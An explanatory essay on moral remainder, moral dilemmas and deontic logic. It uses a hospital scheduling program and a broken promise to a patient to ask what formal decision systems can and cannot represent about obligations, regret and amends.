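# Moral remainder, particular context and the limits of formal decision systems

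## What does it mean to say that a decision system leaves part of morality out?

A formal decision system is a procedure that takes a fixed description of a situation and returns a choice using stated or learned rules, scores or values. Examples include a points table for allocating public housing and software that plans delivery routes or ranks loan applicants. Linear programming, an early mathematical version, rose to prominence during the Second World War. Economists and mathematicians in the United States and the Soviet Union were then looking for the best large-scale policies on limited budgets, in areas from wood production to the allocation of air forces (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, 2023).

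Critics object that formal decision procedures miss part of morality. A person who does the right thing in a hard case may still owe something to whoever lost out, and philosophers call what is still owed moral remainder. The right choice may also depend on the relationships between the people involved, their positions and their shared history. Particularists go further and hold that moral thought does not depend on principles at all. If the critics are right, a procedure that chooses an option from the information on a form could choose the wrong one because the form left out a relevant fact. It could also choose the right one and still leave somebody badly treated.

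### The parts of a decision system

Every decision system needs a description of the situation, a list of options, a score or rule for comparing them, and a step that turns the comparison into a choice. Someone has to settle each of these before the system can run, and doing so takes a good deal of moral judgement.

A formal decision system describes a situation with a finite number of variables. Laufer and colleagues observe that a model of public transport may describe a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level, and leave out every other fact about it. The modeller then decides how to measure those variables. A delivery company that wants cheap routes may give each truck one average figure for fuel use and ignore speed, traffic lights and the grade of fuel. This is usually harmless, but modellers simplify descriptions of people in the same way.

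A modeller who lists the options also makes assumptions about who is deciding and how much they control. For example, a model for setting a regulatory fine may contain a single variable, the amount in dollars. It leaves out the officials, hearings and negotiations that produce real fines, and so also leaves out the question of whether this decision-maker ought to be in charge.

The score, which engineers call the objective, assigns a number to each option. When several goals matter, the designer has to combine them into one number, which means deciding how much of one goal is worth how much of another. In a system that learns from data, nobody writes the final rule by hand, but people still choose the measure of error that training reduces. Laufer and colleagues point out that designers sometimes choose a measure because it is easy to compute.

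Designers can also treat a value as a constraint, a condition that every permitted option must meet. Once an option meets the constraint, exceeding it makes no difference to the choice. If a city requires a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in a new tower, the profit-maximising developer builds exactly that number. It therefore matters a great deal which value is maximised and which is a constraint. A private bus firm may maximise profit subject to a required level of service in poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency may maximise access subject to a budget. Both models include access and money, but they can produce very different bus networks.

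The system then mechanically returns the permitted option with the best score, which is all that "optimal" means here. If someone swaps "maximise" for "minimise", the worst available plan becomes optimal.

### One slot, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one operating slot and two patients waiting for it. Ben would gain 10 units of health from the operation and Ana would gain 9. Ana's surgeon cancelled her operation once and promised her this slot. The hospital fills its slots with a scheduler, a program whose only input is these two numbers. It always picks the patient with the larger number, so it gives the slot to Ben.

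Several facts about Ana are missing from the program's input. She has a relationship with the surgeon as a patient, but her number would still be 9 if they were strangers. The surgeon's role carries professional duties that a visitor with a key to the operating theatre would not have. The two also have a history of one cancellation and one promise. The program's options are limited too. It can return "Ana" or "Ben", but not "Ben, with the next slot for Ana and a telephone call from the surgeon today". It also handles each slot as a fresh problem. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating a run of connected decisions as independent, and under this rule Ana could lose by one unit every week for a year.

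The philosopher W. D. Ross built a case with almost the same structure. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he supposed that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 units for someone he had promised nothing. Ross was attacking the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good, which implies that he ought to break the promise. He thought that hardly anyone really believes this. He said the theory reduces other people to "possible beneficiaries" of one's action, when they may also be one's creditor, spouse, child or friend, or someone to whom one has made a promise.

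Defenders of the theory answered that broken promises damage trust, so the true comparison is between 1,000 plus something for keeping the promise and 1,001 minus something for breaking it, which makes keeping it better. A hospital could make the same argument about patients who learn that its surgeons' promises are worthless, and could put a figure on the damage. Ross replied that if we increase the rival benefit until breaking the promise is again better by the slightest margin, we still have to ask whether that margin frees us from the promise. He added the case of two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Ross thought the duty to keep it survived even though nobody else's trust was at stake.

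None of this proves that Ana should have the slot. The gap in Ross's case is one part in a thousand, whereas Ben's advantage is about 11 per cent of what Ana stands to gain. Ross accepted that a much greater disparity could justify breaking a promise, though he thought no general rule for comparing the strength of such duties was possible. So a reader may think the scheduler was right to choose Ben and still think it left something out.

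### Reasons, obligations and claims that lose

A reason here is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. Most reasons can be outweighed by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on how the two reasons compare. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that each counts to some extent but may not settle what one ought to do.

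An obligation is more than a reason. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that anyone obliged to do something has a reason to do it, but that I can have a reason to go swimming, because I would enjoy it, without being obliged to. Some obligations are owed to everyone, while others come from a friendship, a family tie or a professional role. Ana's 9 units of health are a reason for anyone who could provide them, but the promise gives her surgeon in particular a duty to her.

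Philosophers dispute how the promise does this, and the answer affects what a programmer would have to build. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, argue that a promise turns an existing reason to act for the promisee's sake into a duty. On that account, the surgeon already had a reason to operate on Ana, because it would do her good, and the promise changed the kind of claim she had. A designer who adds a bonus point for promises might then get many cases right while misrepresenting what a promise does.

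A claim can be outweighed or cancelled, and the decision can be the same either way. Suppose Ben's condition worsens overnight and he will die without the slot. The surgeon rightly operates on Ben. Ana's claim still counted, but a stronger one outweighed it. Ross held that in such cases we feel compunction, though not shame, and recognise a duty to make it up somehow to the person we let down. Now suppose instead that Ana rings the surgeon, says she would rather wait until spring and releases the surgeon from the promise. Ben gets the slot again, but the surgeon has nothing to make up to Ana because she cancelled the promise.

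In *Weighing Reasons*, Cullity calls the second relation undermining, in which one fact deprives another of all its weight. In an easy case, a woman's being in labour is a reason to drive her to the hospital, but it stops being one if the hospital is unsafe. In a harder case, a soldier is ordered to seize a tradesman's van, and the soldier's brother would profit because he is in the same trade. The brother's profit might be a small reason to seize the van, or the soldier's role might make it irrelevant to what he does as a soldier. Cullity says the latter view still needs a defence, and warns that a consideration may have weight even if someone ought to ignore it while deliberating.

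The scheduler returns "Ben" whether Ana's claim was outweighed or cancelled, so anyone who later reads its log of choices cannot tell whether the hospital owes her anything.

### Three charges

Someone who complains that the scheduler leaves out Ana's promise may mean that it omits the promise, that it cannot express the promise, or that it lacks standing. Critics often switch between these complaints, but evidence for one may give no support to another.

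An omission is a consideration that the system could take in but was not given. To establish an omission, a critic needs to know what went into the system and show that the same kind of system works with the missing fact added. This is easy with the scheduler, which can be given a field for promises and a number of units that a promise is worth. If a promise counts for more than one unit, Ana wins. If it counts for less, Ben wins, but the comparison now includes her claim. Finding out why the fact was missing takes other evidence. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that uses a formula to pick its cheapest textile supplier and ends up with one whose factory is dangerous. The designers may not have known about the danger, or they may have known and kept quiet, and the formula would look the same in either case. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*,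 sort such failures into ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals. All of these are faults in how people built or used the system. Repairing them may still be difficult, since a surgeon may make a promise in a corridor, and hospitals have no form for recording it.

An expressive limit is a consideration that no setting of the formalism can represent. To prove that one exists, a critic needs an argument that covers every possible setting, which a list of missing inputs cannot do, however long it is. One of Cullity's examples illustrates such an argument. I have more reason to eat at Angela's restaurant than at Bernie's, but I seem to have neither more nor less reason to go to a Chopin concert than to eat at either restaurant. No assignment of a single number to each evening can represent this. If one number is neither larger nor smaller than another, the two are equal, so the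 concert's number would have to equal both Bernie's and Angela's. The restaurants' numbers would then be equal, which contradicts my having more reason to eat at Angela's.

Some philosophers attribute these cases to ignorance or vagueness. The proof also rules out only one formalism, which gives each reason a single number, and Cullity mentions that a range of numbers for each reason might work instead. Critics who say that "formal systems" cannot represent something therefore have to specify which systems they mean.

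Laufer and colleagues observe that any decision can be presented as the solution to some optimisation problem, if one restricts the options and chooses a suitable objective. A program that scores 1 for "Ana" and 0 for everybody else will give Ana the slot. This is not respect for a promise, but it means that a single verdict can never demonstrate an expressive limit. The critic has to find a pattern of verdicts across many cases that a fixed scheme cannot reproduce, or else point to something besides the verdict. The difference between an outweighed promise and a cancelled one is a good candidate, because a program that can output only a name cannot record a continuing duty to Ana. A designer will answer by adding a second output for outstanding duties. Whether that answers the objection depends largely on whether the enlarged program is still the formalism that the critic attacked.

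Practical critics of decision systems often don't claim that the flaws they find are impossible to avoid. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine decision-making algorithms that optimise predictive accuracy and find recurring flaws that they consider hard to fix by technical means. They would treat every application as illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids those flaws. This standard is severe, but it leaves open that some developer might meet it, so it is a weaker claim than saying that these systems have an expressive limit.

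A system lacks standing when it represents a relationship or duty correctly but cannot itself be a party to it. Suppose the hospital has fixed everything, so that the program stores the promise, compares it properly with Ben's need, and reports that the surgeon owes Ana an apology and the next slot. A critic may reply that the program never promised Ana anything and that an apology from it would be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that promissory obligations bind us only towards those to whom we have made promises. It quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a promise creates a new moral relationship between two parties and gives one of them temporary authority over how the other acts. The program records that relationship correctly but is not one of the two parties.

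The system's performance on test cases has no bearing on this charge. To support it, a critic would have to explain what a party to a promise must be able to do or be, and then show that the system falls short. One could reply that the surgeon's diary is not a party to the promise either, and nobody objects to that. The surgeon made the promise and can apologise for breaking it. The hospital may be answerable too, since Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher in the same tradition, allowed that institutions as well as people can hold the power to bind themselves. The charge therefore looks weak against a program that only assists the surgeon. It is stronger where the hospital lets the program, rather than the surgeon, allocate the slot, because the one person who promised it to Ana can then no longer give it to her.

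## What is moral remainder?

Suppose again that Ben will die without the operating slot, and that the surgeon breaks the promise to Ana to save him. The surgeon has chosen rightly, but Ana may still have a complaint. Moral remainder, also called moral residue, can be something the surgeon still owes her, a loss, or a regret that fits the situation.

Ross accepted that we have a duty to make it up to anyone we let down, but he denied that real duties can conflict. He called the conflicting claims *prima facie* duties, and Sayre-McCord (2013) notes in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* that Ross did not regard these as duties in the full sense.

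Bernard Williams in 1965 and Ruth Barcan Marcus in 1980 argued that a person can have two real duties and be unable to fulfil both, which philosophers call a moral dilemma. As evidence, they cited the guilt or regret that people feel afterwards. Their opponents mostly accept that some bad feeling is appropriate but deny that such dilemmas exist.

### Losing duties and false beliefs

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare quoted a notice that a Yorkshire clergyman supposedly put up outside his church, saying that if you have conflicting duties, one of them is not your duty. Ostinelli (2009), in *I dilemmi morali e il significato del rincrescimento*, uses the notice to illustrate the view, which Williams opposed, that a person torn between two duties is mistaken about one of them and could find out which by thinking more clearly.

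In *Ethical Consistency*, Williams (1965) compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose someone believes that a train leaves at six every evening and also that no trains run on Sundays. The two beliefs cannot both be true, and once a timetable shows which is false, the traveller gives it up and has no reason to miss it. Now suppose someone wants to spend Sunday with a friend and also wants to finish a piece of work. Choosing the friend does not show that the wish to finish the work was an error, and the wish may come back later as regret. Williams thought that conflicts of duty are more like conflicts between desires. In Ostinelli's account of the essay, a person who acts on one duty does not discard the other as a mistake.

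According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams argued in a companion essay that rationality requires us to treat a conflict between beliefs as something we could eventually eliminate, but does not require this of ethical conflicts. Beirlaen observes in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* that Williams also stressed that moral conflicts are contingent. For example, the surgeon can both keep a promise to Ana and save Ben in any hospital with two free operating theatres.

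The comparison with desire explains why an overridden duty might keep troubling someone, but it is less good at explaining why it should, since a disappointed desire can linger for no good reason. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to show why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The difference between an outweighed claim and a cancelled one partly supplies this step, because an outweighed claim still counts and so gives the person something to regret. This makes sense of the surgeon's regret, but it does not show that the surgeon had an all-things-considered duty to operate on Ana, as a dilemma would require.

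Marcus dealt with a different worry, that a moral code which produces conflicting duties must be inconsistent. In her example, as Greenspan (1983) reports it, a doctor has two patients who need him equally, and he ought to save each but cannot save both. According to Marcus, the doctor's trouble is that he has a duty under the code to save each patient, not that he is unsure which one to save.

She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The doctor's code is consistent by this definition, because in some possible world there are always enough doctors. Even a single rule can produce a conflict. Sayre-McCord imagines a morality whose only rule is to keep every promise, which a person could not obey if their promises turned out to conflict.

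Marcus's definition answers one objection to moral dilemmas but does not show that any exist. It is also little help to someone facing a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The two rules are consistent because a lawyer could follow both in a possible world where clients never lie under oath, but a lawyer whose client has lied still cannot follow both. Those who deny that dilemmas exist also argue from the logic of "ought", deriving a contradiction from a dilemma and some widely accepted principles.

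### The lorry driver

Williams returned to regret in a later essay, "Moral Luck", with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears about the accident regrets it, but Williams thought the driver would feel something that nobody else could, which he called agent-regret.

In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman distinguishes agent-regret from ordinary regret and from remorse and guilt. Ordinary regret requires only thinking that things would have been better otherwise and wishing to some degree that they had been, so people can regret a hot summer or an event in the distant past. Remorse and guilt require believing that one has done wrong. Agent-regret is like remorse in that only the person who did the act can feel it, but like ordinary regret, it does not presuppose fault. Williams, as quoted by Voyiakis, wrote of the driver that "there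 is something special about his relation to the happening".

Because of this special relation, the driver will want to apologise to the parents or do something for them himself. An insurance fund might pay them more than he could, but Williams thought its payment could not replace the driver's own efforts. Sussman compares the driver to a lecturer who has insulted a student and still needs to apologise even if the head of department issues a statement.

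If the driver apologised, most people would tell him that he had nothing to apologise for, but they would think badly of him if he had decided that for himself before anybody told him. The driver and the bystanders may agree about every fact, including that he was not at fault, so it is hard to see why he alone should reproach himself. One could say that agent-regret is a confusion we are glad to find in people, because somebody who never felt it would probably excuse himself too quickly when he was to blame. Williams thought that any conception of rationality that ruled out agent-regret was insane. Sussman considers this too strong, but he still concludes that agent-regret is rational and distinct from both regret and remorse.

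Unlike the driver, Ana's surgeon acted deliberately, knowing what Ana would lose. A hospital porter can be sorry that Ana lost her slot, but only the surgeon can regret having broken a promise to her. The surgeon can feel this regret without believing it was wrong to save Ben.

In nursing ethics, "moral residue" means the distress that stays with nurses after they go along with something they believe is wrong, often because of a hospital's rules or hierarchy. Philosophers use the phrase differently, applying it to people who may have done what they should.

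### A feeling, a duty and a loss

Philosophers have called at least three things a remainder: a feeling that fits the situation, a new duty, and a loss that nothing can make up for. They often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

A feeling is fitting when the situation warrants it, whether or not anyone feels it. A surgeon who has operated all night may be too tired to feel anything about Ana, but there is still something to regret. A surgeon may also feel wretched for weeks about a patient who had no claim on the slot, but that feeling does not give the patient a claim.

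A new duty is something the surgeon must do because of the choice. Sussman considers a doctor who rightly attends to several patients and neglects another. She may owe the neglected patient an explanation of why the others came first. She may also have special reason to listen to his protests without taking offence, and to make extra efforts for him in future. On this account the surgeon should ring Ana today, explain what happened to Ben and try to get her the next slot. Sussman adds that when someone justifiably passes over the same person repeatedly, that person may have a stronger claim to be helped next time. The hospital's scheduler does not raise Ana's priority because she was passed over.

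A person can apologise to Ana without admitting wrongdoing. Sayre-McCord points out that disappointing somebody's legitimate expectations is one ground for apologising, and a person can do that while acting rightly.

But people sometimes show kindness to someone who loses out without owing it. Simon Blackburn, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for a team. The coach will probably talk to Belinda afterwards and offer her some tips, even though no obligations conflicted. A phone call to Ana could likewise be ordinary decency. A better test is to compare her with another patient who also stood to gain 9 units but had been promised nothing. The surgeon might well call both, but only Ana could say that the surgeon owed her this slot and should now make up for it.

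A loss can outlast both the feeling and the duty. Suppose the delay leaves Ana with permanent numbness in one hand. The surgeon explains and apologises, the hospital pays her compensation, and she has her operation the following week. Everyone has done what they owed her, but her hand is still numb. If the next slot had given her the full 9 units of health, there would have been a duty to provide it but no lasting loss. A program could record a debt to Ana without feeling anything, and could record her numbness without feeling or owing anything.

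### From remorse to dilemmas

The best-known argument that dilemmas exist starts from the feelings. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. If he leaves, he will feel remorse at abandoning her. If he stays, he will feel remorse at having done nothing against the invaders. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, sets out the argument in steps, which in plain words are these:

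1. A person can do A and can do B, but cannot do both, and seems to have a duty to do each.
2. Whichever they do, they will reproach themselves afterwards, and rationally so.
3. Self-reproach is rational only if the person has acted wrongly.
4. So whichever they do, they will have acted wrongly, and the dilemma is genuine.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that premise 2 has three conditions: the person must feel remorse or guilt, the feeling must be appropriate, and it must have been equally appropriate after the other choice. Ana's case does not meet the third condition. The surgeon may feel bad about breaking a promise to her, but would have had far more reason for remorse after keeping it and letting Ben die. Ben's claim overrode hers, so the surgeon faced a conflict but not a dilemma. Ana can therefore have a remainder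 even though the argument does not apply to her case.

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, objected that the argument depends on leaving the feeling unspecified. If the feeling is regret, premise 3 is false, because regret is appropriate whenever some good has been lost or something bad has happened, even unavoidably. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain and rightly think she did nothing wrong. If the feeling is remorse, premise 3 looks much more plausible, because remorse includes the belief that one has done wrong. But then premise 2 assumes that the student would be right to believe this whatever he did, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

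Agent-regret is more personal than the regret McConnell had in mind, but appealing to it does not make the argument sound. If Williams is right, the lorry driver's self-reproach is fitting even though he has done nothing wrong, so his case is a counterexample to premise 3.

Philippa Foot, a British moral philosopher, also doubted that Williams's evidence could support the conclusion. If the argument is about how people see their situation, it proves very little about the situation itself. Ostinelli, who follows Foot, develops the point using Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A Nazi guard tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children, Eva or Jan, will live, and that both will die if she refuses. A decent person who has done wrong will probably feel guilty, but someone who feels something very like guilt has not necessarily done wrong. On Ostinelli's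 account, Sophie could not save both children, so her duty was to save one or the other, and she fulfilled it.

Philosophers call this a disjunctive duty, and in milder cases it seems natural. A rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers does no wrong by saving either. Applied to Sophie, it can sound callous, as though she might as well have tossed a coin. Sayre-McCord replies that a coin toss would satisfy the duty to save one child but could still be an unacceptable way to choose. It might show that she had not appreciated what was at stake, or it might violate a separate duty about how to face such choices.

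Sayre-McCord also has his own argument against dilemmas. He thinks that anyone who says Sophie acted wrongly whichever child she chose casts a victim as a wrongdoer. His argument starts with any moral theory that allows dilemmas but holds that it is unfair to demand the impossible. Wherever the theory produces two duties that a person cannot fulfil together, O(A) and O(B), he replaces them with the single duty O(A or B) and leaves everything else unchanged. The revised theory no longer demands the impossible, so it is fairer by the original theory's own standards.

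One objection is that this describes a better morality but gives no evidence that it is the one we have. Two friends who design fairer laws have not discovered that the existing law is different from what they thought. Sayre-McCord accepts this about law but denies it about morality. He says that working out which principles deserve our allegiance is part of working out what the principles of morality are. This is a large assumption, and he admits to being torn over whether morality can be fair or unfair. He also concedes that his argument fails against a theory whose basic principles directly entail incompatible duties. Even so, it shifts some of the burden of proof onto defenders of dilemmas, who need a reason beyond Sophie's anguish for saying that she did wrong.

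Cholbi agrees that premise 3 fails but thinks that both sides have explained self-reproach badly. Critics of the argument often say that self-reproach is useful because it leads people to make amends or change the institutions that put them in such situations. These good effects don't settle whether self-reproach is an accurate response to what happened. For believers in dilemmas, it is unclear why Sophie should reproach herself if she had no way to avoid acting wrongly. She might as reasonably feel relieved that nothing she could have done would have been right.

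In Cholbi's own explanation, people who think hard about a moral conflict assume it has an answer and try to find it. They need not know that every conflict has one, just as scientists can look for a unified theory without knowing that one exists. Following Kant, Cholbi calls such an assumption a regulative ideal. A terrible conflict threatens the ideal, and because the ideal is their own, people feel they have let morality and themselves down, even if they decided correctly. This self-reproach is rational, and it is not an admission of wrongdoing. Cholbi therefore takes no position on whether dilemmas exist.

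His account fits Sartre's student, who may never be sure that he chose well. It fits Ana's surgeon less well, because the surgeon had no doubt that Ben should go first. Ana and the promise trouble the surgeon, and even perfect deliberation would not change that. Cholbi accepts Ross's point that breaking a minor promise to help someone in dire need leaves a residue without being a dilemma, so he needs something besides the regulative ideal to explain that residue.

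### What survives without dilemmas

If there are no genuine dilemmas, Ana loses very little. It is still fitting for the surgeon to regret breaking the promise, and to regret it as the person who broke it. The surgeon also still has a duty to explain and to make it up to Ana, a duty Ross accepted even though he denied that real duties conflict. Her hand is numb whichever theory of obligation is right. If remorse requires wrongdoing, the surgeon no longer has grounds for it, although Sayre-McCord allows that even guilt may sometimes be appropriate in a person who did nothing wrong.

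Williams suspected that conventional moral theories could not accept even this much. He complained that they resist the idea of a moral cost because they cannot admit that anything morally bad remains in a right act. Sussman answers that such theories need to give up only the assumption, which he traces to Aristotle, that a virtuous person who sees what is right will do it wholeheartedly. A surgeon can be certain about Ben and still act reluctantly. Critics of the hospital's scheduler therefore don't have to prove that dilemmas exist before complaining that it ignores what the hospital owes Ana.

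The philosopher Lisa Tessman thinks that an unavoidable moral failure can also remain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she divides moral requirements into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. If someone fails to meet a negotiable requirement, some other good can adequately compensate for it. Violating a non-negotiable requirement imposes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit counterbalances. Tessman argues that two non-negotiable requirements can conflict, and that a person facing such a conflict will fail morally whatever they do.

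The promise to Ana looks negotiable if the next slot would have done her as much good. In a different case, Ana and Ben will both die without the operation, and the surgeon has promised neither of them anything. If each patient's claim is non-negotiable, the surgeon fails one by saving the other. Alan Donagan, who held that some moral rules are absolute, would deny that such rules must lead to dilemmas, because he thought each rule contains unstated conditions that account for its apparent exceptions. A rule about saving patients might apply only where the surgeon can save them all. Supporters of a disjunctive duty would say that the surgeon had to save one patient or the other, and did.

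Sayre-McCord objects that it is unfair to claim that people in dilemmas deserve blame or condemnation, and says the force of this objection depends on how seriously we take the judgement that someone did wrong. The objection is much weaker against the view that the surgeon failed the patient who died but deserves no blame for it. Defenders of that view give up remorse as proof of the failure, so they have to show in some other way that the surgeon was still required to meet the dead patient's claim.

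## Can a formal system keep track of the duty it overrides?

In the earlier case, Ana and Ben will both die without the operation, and the surgeon can save only one of them. Anyone who thinks the surgeon fails the patient who dies seems committed to saying that the surgeon ought to operate on Ana and also ought to operate on Ben. In the standard logic of obligation, these two claims lead to a contradiction. A system built on that logic therefore has to delete one of them, and it then has no record of a duty that could give the surgeon a reason to apologise later.

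Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Logicians have often modelled it on the logic of necessity, a comparison that Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2013), in *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, trace to medieval philosophers and to Leibniz, who described the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. If A is necessary and B is necessary, then "A and B" is necessary. Logicians who treat duty as a kind of necessity get the same rule for duties, called agglomeration. If OA means "it ought to be that A", then OA and OB together imply O(A and B).

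### How two duties become a contradiction

Let A stand for "the surgeon operates on Ana in this slot" and B for "the surgeon operates on Ben in this slot".

1. OA.
2. OB.
3. The surgeon cannot do both A and B.
4. If OA and OB, then O(A and B). This is agglomeration.
5. So O(A and B), from lines 1, 2 and 4.
6. If O(A and B), then the surgeon can do both A and B. This is an instance of "ought implies can".
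7. So the surgeon can do both, which contradicts line 3.

Lines 1 to 3 only describe a dilemma and are consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even OA and O(not A) do not formally contradict each other, because the contradictory of OA is "it is not the case that OA". The contradiction comes from adding lines 4 and 6, so anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject one of those two lines.

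E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected "ought implies can". On their view, the surgeon may have a duty to operate on both patients, even though nobody could fulfil it and it doesn't help the surgeon decide what to do. Williams rejected agglomeration instead. On his view, the surgeon has a duty to operate on each patient and can fulfil either duty, but has no duty to operate on both. Other words of approval seem to work this way. A doctor may think it sensible for a patient to take one painkiller, and sensible to take another, without thinking it sensible to take both. A defender of agglomeration will answer that the doctor is recommending one or the other, which brings back the disjunctive duty that opponents of dilemmas assign to Sophie.

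Rejecting agglomeration is not enough, however, because two other principles also lead to a contradiction. The first is that an act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden, so OA rules out O(not A). The second is that if an act is obligatory, so is anything it makes unavoidable. Operating on Ben makes not operating on Ana unavoidable, so OB implies O(not A), which OA rules out. According to the encyclopedia, these principles are harder to deny than agglomeration or "ought implies can". Lemmon believed in dilemmas, but he warned that a deontic logic that let the same act be obligatory and forbidden would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

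Most believers in dilemmas therefore attack the carry-over principle. One counterexample comes from Stephen Langton, who died in 1228 and observed that a man can visit his sick father only if his father is sick. Langton was discussing what the man wills, but Gabbay and colleagues adapt the example to duty. The man may have a duty to visit his sick father, but it does not follow that his father ought to be sick. This is a good counterexample to the principle as stated, but it may not save the surgeon's dilemma, because a logician could restrict the principle to things within the person's control. The restricted principle would not apply to the father's illness, but it would still apply to the surgeon's choice whether to operate on Ana.

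### Combining duties selectively

If we drop agglomeration altogether, we also lose some good reasoning. Suppose the surgeon ought to ring Ana or write to her, but ought not to ring her because she has asked for no calls. The surgeon clearly ought to write, but we have to combine the two duties to reach that conclusion.

Bas van Fraassen (1973), in *Values and the Heart's Command*, looked for a logic that allowed dilemmas but could still derive new duties from existing ones. His solution, as van der Torre and Tan describe it, was to combine duties only when they are consistent. The duty to ring or write is consistent with the duty not to ring, so the surgeon ought to write. The duties to operate on Ana and not to operate on her are inconsistent, so they remain separate. The drawback is that the surgeon both ought to operate on Ana and ought not to, which is what Lemmon warned against.

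Van Fraassen also ran into a technical problem, a version of which van der Torre and Tan call van Fraassen's paradox. Given OA, the carry-over principle implies that the surgeon ought to operate on Ana or paint the theatre green, since operating on her makes that statement true. The duty to Ben means that the surgeon ought not to operate on Ana. These two duties are consistent, so we may combine them, which implies that the surgeon ought to paint the theatre green. The same argument works for any other act, so a single dilemma makes everything obligatory.

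The natural repair is to keep a list of the original demands and combine only those. The list contains demands to save Ana and to save Ben, but none about paint. Van der Torre and Tan report that van Fraassen himself wondered whether he needed a language that could refer directly to the imperatives behind the duties. A logic with such a list stores the source of each duty, which it would have to do anyway to record what the surgeon owes Ana.

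### Default logic

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), John Horty developed this approach using default logic, which computer scientists devised for conclusions that new information can overturn. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but if we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion. Horty treats reasons as default rules of this kind and ranks them by priority.

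In the earlier case, only Ben will die without the slot. Under one default, the surgeon's promise is a reason to operate on Ana, and under another, Ben's danger is a reason to operate on Ben. Both apply, but they conflict, and the one about Ben has higher priority, so the surgeon ought to operate on Ben. Anyone who inspects the reasoning can still see that the default about the promise applied and was outweighed. If Ana had released the surgeon from the promise, that default would have been excluded before the comparison. Unlike the scheduler's output, default logic can therefore distinguish an outweighed promise from a cancelled one.

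When both patients will die without surgery, neither default has priority, and there are two acceptable sets of conclusions, one for each patient. Horty offers two deontic logics for such cases. In the first, the surgeon ought to do whatever follows from at least one acceptable set, so the surgeon ought to operate on Ana and ought to operate on Ben. This allows dilemmas but gives up unrestricted agglomeration. In the second, the surgeon ought to do only what follows from every acceptable set, which is to operate on one patient or the other. This keeps agglomeration but rules out the dilemma. Both logics use the same machinery, so we can't use default logic to settle whether dilemmas exist.

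It also leaves someone else to decide the priorities, and even a complete ranking may not be enough. Jörg Hansen, a logician at Leipzig, says that conditional commands with priorities produce an "order puzzle" that existing approaches do not resolve satisfactorily. For example, a nurse tells a clerk to ring every patient who loses a slot, and Ana has lost hers. A consultant, who outranks the nurse, tells the clerk to write nothing in Ana's file. The hospital director, who outranks them both, has ordered clerks to record every call in the patient's file. Until the clerk rings Ana, only the nurse's and the consultant's orders apply. If the clerk obeys both, the call brings the director's order into force, and the clerk is now disobeying the most senior of the three. The clerk could avoid this by not ringing, or by ringing and recording the call despite the consultant's order. It is far from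 clear which of these a sensible ranking should produce.

### Duties that begin with a failure

So far the logic has preserved the promise to Ana but has not produced a duty to make amends for breaking it. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that duties of this kind are surprisingly hard to express. His example has four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
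2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and each seems to add something. In standard deontic logic, however, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Rewriting sentence 3 as "it ought to be that, if he does not go, he does not tell them" avoids the contradiction. But the logic treats an "if" sentence as true whenever its first half is false, so the rewritten sentence follows from his duty to go. The same duty also implies "it ought to be that, if he does not go, he tells them he is coming", so the rewritten sentence gives Jones no guidance once he has stayed at home.

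A surgeon who makes a promise ought to keep it, and ought to apologise if they don't. In standard deontic logic, what ought to be is what happens in every ideal world, and in an ideal world the surgeon keeps the promise and has nothing to apologise for. Many logicians responded with conditional obligations, which depend on what happens in the best worlds where a given condition holds. In the best worlds where the surgeon breaks the promise, the surgeon apologises.

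This works, but the logician then has to decide when a conditional duty becomes an ordinary one. If Jones's staying at home always activates the duty not to tell his neighbours, and his duty to go always activates the duty to tell them, the contradiction returns, so logicians have to restrict one of these steps. The problem matters for ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that people do wrong so often that a moral theory would have limited practical use if it didn't tell them what to do afterwards.

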